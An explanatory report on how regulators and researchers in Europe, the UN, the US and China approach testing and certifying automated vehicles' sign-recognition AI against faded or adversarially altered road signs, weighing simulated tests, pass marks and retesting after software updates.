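ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) takes a similar approach to AI in road vehicles. (A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard.) It covers harmful behaviour caused by a trained model's limits, design mistakes or hardware faults, and gives guidance on choosing training data, testing the model and monitoring it in use. It sets no minimum accuracy for sign recognition.

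Safety engineers therefore handle a stop sign faded by the sun, while security engineers handle one with an optimised sticker. This division is awkward because the two signs may look alike and cause the same error. Either team could take on AdvWT's computer-designed rust, or each might leave it to the other. Wear and attacks need different tests, as explained earlier, but a manufacturer could run both on the same simulated roads and share the results.

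### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closer than any vehicle rule to describing the problem of adversarial road signs. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to manipulate them. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the article calls adversarial examples or model evasion. Road signs altered to mislead a vehicle's perception model fit this description.

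Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not bind carmakers directly. Article 2 exempts AI in products covered by certain older laws from most of the act, and Annex I lists the two main EU vehicle approval laws among them. But Articles 107 and 109 amend those two laws to require the European Commission to take the act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, into account when it writes further rules on AI safety components in vehicles.

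An authority therefore cannot refuse to approve a car just because its sign reader would fail Article 15. The Commission would first have to add a corresponding requirement to a vehicle rule, and the wording "take into account" lets it decide how much of the article to carry over. It might require tests on adversarial signs or conclude that Regulation 155 already covers the matter.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the act, has since entered into force, according to ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The Commission proposed it in November 2025, chiefly to postpone the obligations for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A postponement makes little difference to carmakers, because Article 15 did not apply to them. The proposal also kept vehicles among the products that the act covers only through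 other laws.

### UN Regulation 185 on automated driving

After the forum's vote in June 2026, Regulation 185 still had to pass an objection period before it could come into force. Under the 1958 agreement on vehicle regulations, the United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of the draft on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. Blocking it would take objections from 13 of the 62 members by the end of January 2027. That is unlikely, because more than half the members took part in the vote and all of them voted in favour, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Once the regulation applies, a vehicle approved in one participating country can be sold in the others without further checks.

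The United States, Canada and China belong to a separate 1998 agreement, under which the forum adopted the parallel global technical regulation. Each country decides how much of the regulation to put into national law.

Both texts centre on the safety case described earlier. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, notes that the performance requirements are qualitative. For instance, the system must "detect and respond to objects and events relevant to" its driving, but the draft does not specify how many stop signs the system may miss.

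The benchmark for the whole system is a competent and careful human driver. This benchmark works for altered signs because most studies use only signs that a person can still read. If careful drivers stop at a stickered sign and the car drives through, the car falls short of the benchmark. *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, summarises the manufacturer's duty as preventing only harm that is reasonably foreseeable. After almost a decade of published attacks, it would be hard to call altered signs unforeseeable, but a manufacturer could still argue that attacks on public roads are too rare to make the risk unreasonable.

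AUTOCRYPT describes the new rules' approach to cybersecurity as consistent with Regulation 155, so the rules don't seem to close the gap in Annex 5. A manufacturer could include simulated tests with altered signs in its safety case, subject to the credibility rules described earlier, but doing so would be voluntary.

The details are still changing. The forum may adopt official guidance on the rules in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation and UN* (2026). In September 2026, the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 had no instructions for assessing them. The following month, Japan proposed reviewing end-to-end systems, whose decisions are hard to trace and reproduce. The Netherlands has suggested auditing how manufacturers manage AI instead of testing each product.

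### The European test of speed limit reading

Approval authorities already test one kind of sign recognition. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets out the test procedures for intelligent speed assistance, the system that tells drivers the speed limit or helps them keep to it. An authority can approve the system as part of a car or as a separate unit, so the tests evaluate an actual product.

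The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/...* (2021) lists each country's signs and the speed the system should report for them. In the Slovenian section, for example, the system should read sign 2232-2 as 20 km/h in every class of vehicle from passenger cars to heavy lorries. The system must also work on public roads, where the pass mark is usually given as a correct speed limit for at least 90 percent of the distance driven. By that measure, a car could display the wrong limit for 40 km of a 400 km drive and still pass.

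The test checks the speed limit the system reports, regardless of its source. A car with a good map can therefore pass with a mediocre camera. This is reasonable for a driver's aid, but a pass is little evidence of how well the perception model works.

The catalogue shows signs in their legal designs. A test drive may go past a few faded or stickered signs by chance, but probably no adversarial ones. Adding a realistic number of adversarial signs would not change the result much. Models A and B from the earlier comparison correctly read 98 − 37p and 94 − 16p percent of signs, respectively, when a share p is altered. If every sign governs the same length of road and there is no map, model A passes until about 22 percent of signs are altered, and model B until 25 percent. On a normal road both pass easily, and A scores higher even though an attacker would find it easier to fool.

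The lenient pass mark reflects the system's modest role. The European Commission says speed assistance prompts drivers to slow down but leaves them in full control of their speed. A car that drives itself at the speed it reads has no driver controlling its speed, so passing this test would be weak evidence of its safety and almost no evidence of its security. To cover attacks, the test would need a separate set of altered signs with its own pass mark, because an average over distance hides rare failures.

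### The United States and China

American manufacturers certify their own cars as meeting the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issues. They do not need a regulator's approval before selling a car. Federal law requires the standards to be specific and objective, as Sidley points out, and none of them covers sign recognition or cybersecurity. A manufacturer can therefore validly certify a car without testing it on altered signs.

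NHTSA's voluntary advice is more explicit than the binding UN rule. *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022) lists modified road signs, blinded cameras and false satellite signals among the sensor risks that manufacturers should consider, but nobody checks whether they have done so before a car goes on sale.

The agency acts mainly after vehicles go on sale, by investigating defects and securing recalls, and it doesn't have to wait for a crash. In 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet, although no criminal was known to have used the method. An altered sign is a harder case because the manufacturer could argue that the fault lies in the sign.

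NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (January 2026) invited opinions on the draft global regulation, including possible conflicts with American standards. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own law, though the regulation may still influence what American regulators accept as good evidence. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and will take comments until at least July 2027. The proposed chapters include safety cases, testing methods and roadworks, but none is specifically about cybersecurity.

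China, like Europe, requires approval before sale. Its mandatory security standard, GB 44495-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. It requires a management system, as Regulation 155 does, but adds specific technical requirements and test methods, mostly for a car's external connections, communications, software updates and stored data. China's representative told the UN forum's experts in January 2026 that the country's automated-driving regulation builds on the global draft "with additional and more detailed provisions", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). Rules written that way could more easily include a fixed test with altered signs than the UN texts, which let the manufacturer choose most of the evidence.

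## The case for and against certifying vehicles with simulated sign tests

Between 2020 and 2024, European researchers and public bodies drew up four proposals for checking the AI in vehicles against attacks. All four go further than the approval rules now in force, but none would certify a car on simulated signs alone.

### Four European proposals

The earliest proposal for such tests came from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. Baldini (2020), in *Testing and certification of automated vehicles (AV) including cybersecurity and artificial intelligence*, recommended testing a vehicle's AI in simulation, on a closed track and in normal traffic before approval. Of the three, simulation can cover the most situations, including signs that someone has obscured to confuse the car. Because preparing the scenes takes so much work, Baldini wanted governments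 and industry to share it. He thought this would also make the tests more impartial.

He also listed possible criteria for picking a manageable number of scenes. One is consistency with real traffic data, which would tend to exclude adversarial signs because they hardly ever appear there. There still seems to be no official set of scenes with altered signs.

*Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 joint report by the JRC and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, includes a small demonstration of two attacks on a YOLOv5 detector trained on German road scenes. In the first, Dede, Hamon and colleagues slightly changed pixels across a whole image, and the detector reported more than 100 signs instead of two. A real attacker would need to break into the car's computer to do this. In the second, they changed a few pixels on a "keep right"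 sign, as a sticker might, and the detector identified it as "priority road". They edited stored images in both cases and printed nothing, so the demonstration shows that the detector was vulnerable but not that a car would be.

Dede and colleagues called for systematic validation of models and their data throughout a vehicle's life, including after every update. They suggested replaying the same situation before and after an update to compare the car's decisions. They did not say which body should do the testing, and regulators do not seem to have turned the recommendation into an approval rule that requires tests with altered signs.

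The third proposal, *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*, is the only one that tried out an audit on a sign classifier. It came from the car parts maker ZF, Germany's federal cybersecurity office (BSI) and the testing company TÜViT. Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues drafted 50 requirements, graded them by the four risk levels that carmakers already use for faults in electronics, and applied three of the requirements to a ResNet-18 model trained on the German GTSRB signs.

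| Requirement | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Performance stays within the allowed worst-case error | Accuracy above 90% in simulated heavy rain | 79%, fail |
| The same | Accuracy above 90% under a digital attack | 21%, fail |
| Training and test images are independent | Review of documents and code | Pass |
| The model's decisions can be explained | Heat maps of the parts of the image that mattered most | Pass |

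A network can evidently pass two of these requirements while misreading almost four in five attacked signs, so the choice of requirements matters a great deal. The attack changed the digital images directly, but Alagarswamy and colleagues say testing against physical attacks is more important. They chose sign recognition from ten possible uses of AI partly because it was simple and cheap to test.

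A follow-up project was due to produce concrete test criteria by September 2024, according to B2B Cyber Security. In January 2025, BSI's *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (2025) reached the UN working party that prepares rules on automated vehicles. In an earlier conference talk, BSI (2023) said that methods and tools for auditing AI either did not exist or were not yet practical enough.

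The security part of the French PRISSMA project is the most complete scheme. In *Cybersecurity Objectives for Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, Bannour, Cassou-Mounat and colleagues designed it to supplement type approval for automated transport services such as shuttles. An independent, accredited laboratory would survey the known attacks on comparable AI and try them within fixed limits on time, expertise and equipment. The developer would help by arguing which attacks could apply to its product.

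A certificate for a component would last five years, and the developer would report newly discovered weaknesses every month during that time. When it expired, the laboratory would look for weaknesses again and could extend it by two years. Bannour and colleagues expected the first evaluations to fail, so they proposed a trial of the scheme, then restricted service (at low speed, for example), and then full certification.

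They also urged the project's partners to find an organisation to run the scheme before PRISSMA ended in April 2024. The project's closing white paper, *Evaluer et homologuer des systèmes de mobilité automatisés et autonomes* (Arbaretier, Bohn and colleagues, 2024), still describes approval of such AI as a prospect. GRVA's January 2025 agenda, *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles*, lists a document with the same title in English beside BSI's guideline.

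### From a test score to a certificate

An authority could go further than these proposals and certify a car's sign reader for scoring well on simulated roads with altered signs. The test would be cheap to repeat, and manufacturers could no longer leave altered signs out of their risk assessments. It would also make cars comparable, whereas Bannour and colleagues warn that evaluations tailored to each product are hard to compare.

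The authority would be relying on five premises:

1. The alterations in the test represent what attackers can do.
2. The simulator is adequate for testing them.
3. The score tracks danger on the road.
4. The pass mark is justified.
5. The result survives software updates.

### Attacks that the test leaves out

Random testing can establish a good deal about random signs. Suppose the simulated car reads the sign correctly in all 3,000 scenes that a computer has drawn at random from a large collection. If its true failure rate for the collection is p, the chance of this result is

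(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

which falls to 5 percent when p is just under 0.1 percent. A car with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of such a clean result. The tester can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the car fails in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 scenes of this kind.

The calculation assumes 3,000 independent draws. If the scenes contain only 30 sticker designs, each seen from 100 positions, the test may amount to only 30 independent draws, which would raise the limit to about 10 percent.

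Even with 3,000 different designs, the limit does not apply to a sign that an attacker chooses afterwards. If one design in 2,000 fools the car, the car still has a 22 percent chance of passing the whole test. An attacker with a good copy of the network would need to try about 2,000 random designs to find one that worked. At CARLA-GeAR's speed of roughly ten seconds per image, that would take a little over five hours, and optimisation would usually be faster. The attacker could then put the design on a stop sign at a busy junction. The car's failure rate would still be 0.05 percent for random scenes, as the test implied, but close to 100 percent for that sign.

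Supporters of certification can reply that the tester should search for weaknesses too. An authority could hire an attack team, give it the network's parameters and let it optimise signs against that network. Instead of a failure rate, the team would report its effort and what it found, for example that five specialists found no working sign in 40 days. Security laboratories already assess other products this way, and such a report is much closer to what an authority wants to know about an attacker.

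If a team tests a car and finds no weakness, how reassuring that is depends on how good the team is at finding them. Suppose a car has a 50 percent chance of having an exploitable weakness, and a team would find it 70 percent of the time. If the team finds nothing, the chance that the weakness exists falls to 23 percent. If a second, independent team also finds nothing, it falls to 8 percent. In practice, both teams would have read the same papers and would probably miss the same things, so the second team's result would lower the chance by less.

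Cost is the main difficulty. Bannour and colleagues say that 40 days of searching are worth more than 10, but also that attacks on AI can be too expensive to expect much effort from the evaluator, and they ask only for a "minimal exploitability assessment". They rely partly on the developer's view of which attacks apply, although they warn elsewhere that companies assessing themselves overlook their own mistakes and may be tempted to improve the results. A laboratory could reduce this risk by always running at least one white-box attack of its own.

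New kinds of attack are harder to deal with, because no team can try a method that nobody has thought of. A list of attacks from 2024 would not have included DiffSign's artwork or the infrared fan. The authority could update the list every year, but that would not help with cars it had already certified. Under the PRISSMA scheme, the monthly reports would cover new attacks, and a product with an exploitable weakness would need a new certificate. The European database of vehicle vulnerabilities that Baldini proposes could supply the information. With these additions, a certificate would mean that the car had resisted the attacks known on a certain date. This is a weaker claim than the first premise, but a laboratory can check it.

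### The simulator and the score

The simulator may reproduce ordinary signs well and adversarial ones badly. An authority could deal with much of this by limiting the certificate to distances and lighting in which tests with printed signs had confirmed the simulated results. Baldini adds that the simulator should be able to reproduce worn sensors and brakes. A car that passed with a new camera might fail with an eight-year-old one behind a dirty windscreen.

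The third premise fails for any test that scores images one at a time. The classifier in the trial audit received already cropped signs, so its accuracy could not show whether a car would find the sign, keep track of it or stop. The defenders have a good answer, which is that the authority can choose a better score. It could use SysHA and SysAA, or have the complete software drive the simulated car and count missed stops and unnecessary braking.

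A simulated sign test would count a missed stop at an empty crossroads as much as one at a school unless the certifying authority weighted junctions by traffic and speed. Manufacturers would probably argue over the weights. The authority would also need results for the whole car, including its map and memory, so a supplier could not obtain the certificate for a camera alone.

### Where to set the pass mark

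Alagarswamy and colleagues used a pass mark of 90 percent but stressed that it was only an example and that experts would have to justify a real one. They reasoned that heavy rain is common in Germany and that 90 percent accuracy would still make a driver's aid reliable enough. A system that controlled the brakes would need a different figure.

A network can also average 90 percent while failing completely on some types of sign. The rain test used 2,580 images, and GTSRB has 43 types of sign. If the images were spread evenly over the types, a network could misread every stop sign and still score 97.7 percent, or misread every image of four types and pass with 90.7 percent. This matters more in a test of attacks than in a rain test, because an attacker can choose to alter only those four types. A sensible test would at least have a separate pass mark for each safety-critical sign.

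The authority cannot derive a usable pass mark from the amount of harm it is willing to accept, because nobody knows how many signs attackers would alter. Suppose it will tolerate one missed stop a year because of altered signs, and 500 cars of the certified model pass each altered sign before someone cleans it. If attackers alter one stop sign a year, the acceptable miss rate is 0.2 percent of encounters. If they alter 1,000, it is 0.0002 percent. Even if random trials were good evidence about attacks, the authority would need about 1,500 trials without a miss to support the first rate and 1.5 million to support the second.

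A comparison with careful human drivers avoids that problem and matches the benchmark in the new UN rules. The authority could show people the same altered signs and require the car to do at least as well. But adversarial signs are designed to fool machines, not people, so the car starts at a disadvantage. In the PatchCleanser tests described earlier, the best defended network read 86 percent of patched signs. If the pass mark were near human performance, every car on the market might therefore fail, but a mark low enough for every car to pass would not require any of them to improve.

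Defenders of certification can fairly say that accepted pass marks, such as the 90 percent in the European speed-limit test, are often conventions too. An authority could start with a mark that excludes only the worst systems and raise it on a published timetable. Baldini suggests that some results should be statistical rather than pass or fail, although he expects success rates at or near 100 percent where safety is at stake.

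The authority could instead base the pass mark on the attacker's effort, so that a car passes if a team of a given size cannot defeat it in a given time. Bannour and colleagues would make these limits proportional to the threat. The authority would no longer have to estimate how often attacks happen, but it would have to decide how many days of searching are enough, which is also partly arbitrary.

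### After a software update

Strictly speaking, a security certificate applies only to the version that the laboratory examined. Bannour and colleagues say it no longer applies if even one byte of code changes. Evaluations under the Common Criteria, the main international standard for the security of IT products, take months and sometimes years. If an evaluation took three months and the maker updated its cars every six weeks, the certified version would be two updates old when the certificate arrived.

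An update may consist only of new weights for the same network. Baldini argues that the tester should then test all existing functions again, as well as any new ones. He also counts as an update any new calibration settings that a maker sends out to compensate for ageing sensors. For simplicity, the white paper by Arbaretier and colleagues assumes that the network has finished learning before the evaluation and always gives the same output for the same input. This assumption makes a test repeatable, but it does not help once the maker installs a different network.

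For ordinary software, the usual solution is to identify which parts have changed and test only those. Bannour and colleagues propose this for PRISSMA. The developer, the evaluator and the scheme's owner would decide together which tests to repeat. This approach suits a change to the dashboard display better than a retrained network, because training can alter every weight at once, and an engineer cannot tell from the list of changes which signs the network will now misread.

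The 2,400-image test set described earlier takes six to seven hours to generate, so the authority could repeat the full simulated test for every update before the maker releases it. Being able to repeat the test this often is probably the best argument for using simulated signs in certification, since no test track could keep up with a new version every six weeks.

After each retraining, the tester would have to search for new adversarial signs, which takes longer than repeating a fixed test. Suppose version 1 of a sign reader misreads 40 of 1,000 altered signs, and the maker adds those 40 to the training images. Version 2 then misreads only two. It may have become more robust, or it may just have learned those particular signs. The test signs were also optimised against version 1, so for version 2 they are transferred attacks, which can be far weaker.

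Some bodies would narrow what the certificate covers. GlobalPlatform's *AI Cybersecurity in Automotive* (2026) says that full Common Criteria certification may be difficult for AI that changes, and favours SESIP, a more modular method. The certificate would apply to one AI component in a defined configuration, and the evaluation would also examine how the maker updates and retrains it. A secure update process stops outsiders from installing a harmful model, but it does not show that the maker's new model reads altered signs as well as the old one.

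Authorities also need to know about a software update before they can retest the new version. Germany's TÜV association says authorities lack access to data on software changes and calls for independent tests of safety-critical AI, eMove360 reports. The association's members sell such tests, so they would benefit.

### Secret tests and repeated attempts

A carmaker can train its network on the test's own streets, stickers and lighting, which can raise its score without making the car safer. Carmakers will almost inevitably do this if the authority publishes every scene. Baldini proposes restricting access to sensitive scenes in a common database, but he also wants industry to help write the simulated tests, so the companies involved would know what the tests contain.

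As a compromise, the authority could publish the rules for generating scenes and a set of practice scenes, then use a secret random seed to generate new ones for the real test. If a car read 97 percent of altered signs in the practice scenes and 85 percent in equally difficult new ones, the maker would probably have tuned it to the practice set. New scenes from the same simulator would not reveal whether a network had adapted to the simulator's graphics, so the authority would also need a second simulator or some printed signs.

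Keeping the test scenes secret raises a fairness problem, because a maker that fails will want to see the evidence. The authority could show it the failed scenes after the decision and then replace them, which is easy in simulation. The authority should be more careful about publishing adversarial signs that fool the cars, since anyone could print them before the maker had repaired the cars.

Repeated attempts make it more likely that a network below the required accuracy will pass by luck. Suppose the pass mark is 90 percent on 500 images and a network's true accuracy is 88 percent. The network has about a 9 percent chance of passing on one attempt, but about a 60 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts with new images each time. The authority should therefore limit the number of attempts or count all of them together. It should also stop makers from going to several laboratories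 and reporting only the best result.

Keeping the test scenes secret makes the score more reliable, but it does little to stop attackers, who design their signs to fool the car and don't need to see the test.

### Narrower uses

The same simulated roads could support more modest decisions, which depend on fewer of the five premises.

| Use | Decision | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Which altered signs to print for track tests | Signs that fool the simulated car are more likely than others to fool the real one |
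| Regression testing | Whether to hold back an update | The simulator's errors affect both versions about equally |
| Part of a safety case | How much weight to give one part of the maker's argument | The simulator is valid for the stated conditions, and the maker states which attacks it tried |
| Minimum hurdle | Whether to refuse approval | The attacks in the test are possible on a real road |
| Full certification | Whether to call the car secure against altered signs | All five premises |

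Screening needs no pass mark, because the track test gives the final result. Regression testing can also work fairly well with a poor simulator. If the simulator exaggerates every attack by the same amount, a new version that misreads more signs than the old one is still probably worse. But regression testing would miss any new weakness to attacks the simulator cannot reproduce.

In a safety case, the maker can combine simulated results with other evidence. SUNRISE, an EU research project, completed a framework of this kind in 2025. According to CORDIS, the EU's research information service, the framework combines scenarios, test environments, a safety argument, monitoring of cars in service and audits. PRISSMA planned a similar file, in which other kinds of proof would supplement the tests, according to STRMTG, the French authority that accredits assessors of automated transport. A maker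 could argue, for instance, that a sticker fools the camera but the map prevents a missed stop, and support this with closed-loop tests.

This flexibility is also the weakness of a safety case. If no result leads automatically to refusal, a maker can explain away a bad score, and an assessor without an attack team may find it hard to object. A fixed test is much harder to dispute. BSI's experience suggests that such a test has to come from practical trials. eeNews Europe's *R&D project develops security guidelines for AI applications in cars* quotes one of its officials as saying that "testing standards cannot be developed on paper".

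A fixed sign test could serve as a minimum hurdle for approval. The authority would reject any car that misread a known, printable alteration in simulation and again on a track, while a car that passed would only move on to the rest of the assessment. The test would not need to cover every attack, because a single realistic failure would be enough to refuse approval. The authority would still have to decide how many misread encounters count as a failure. Buyers might also take a pass as proof that the car is secure. To discourage this, the authority could print the software version, the date and the list of attacks tested on the certificate.
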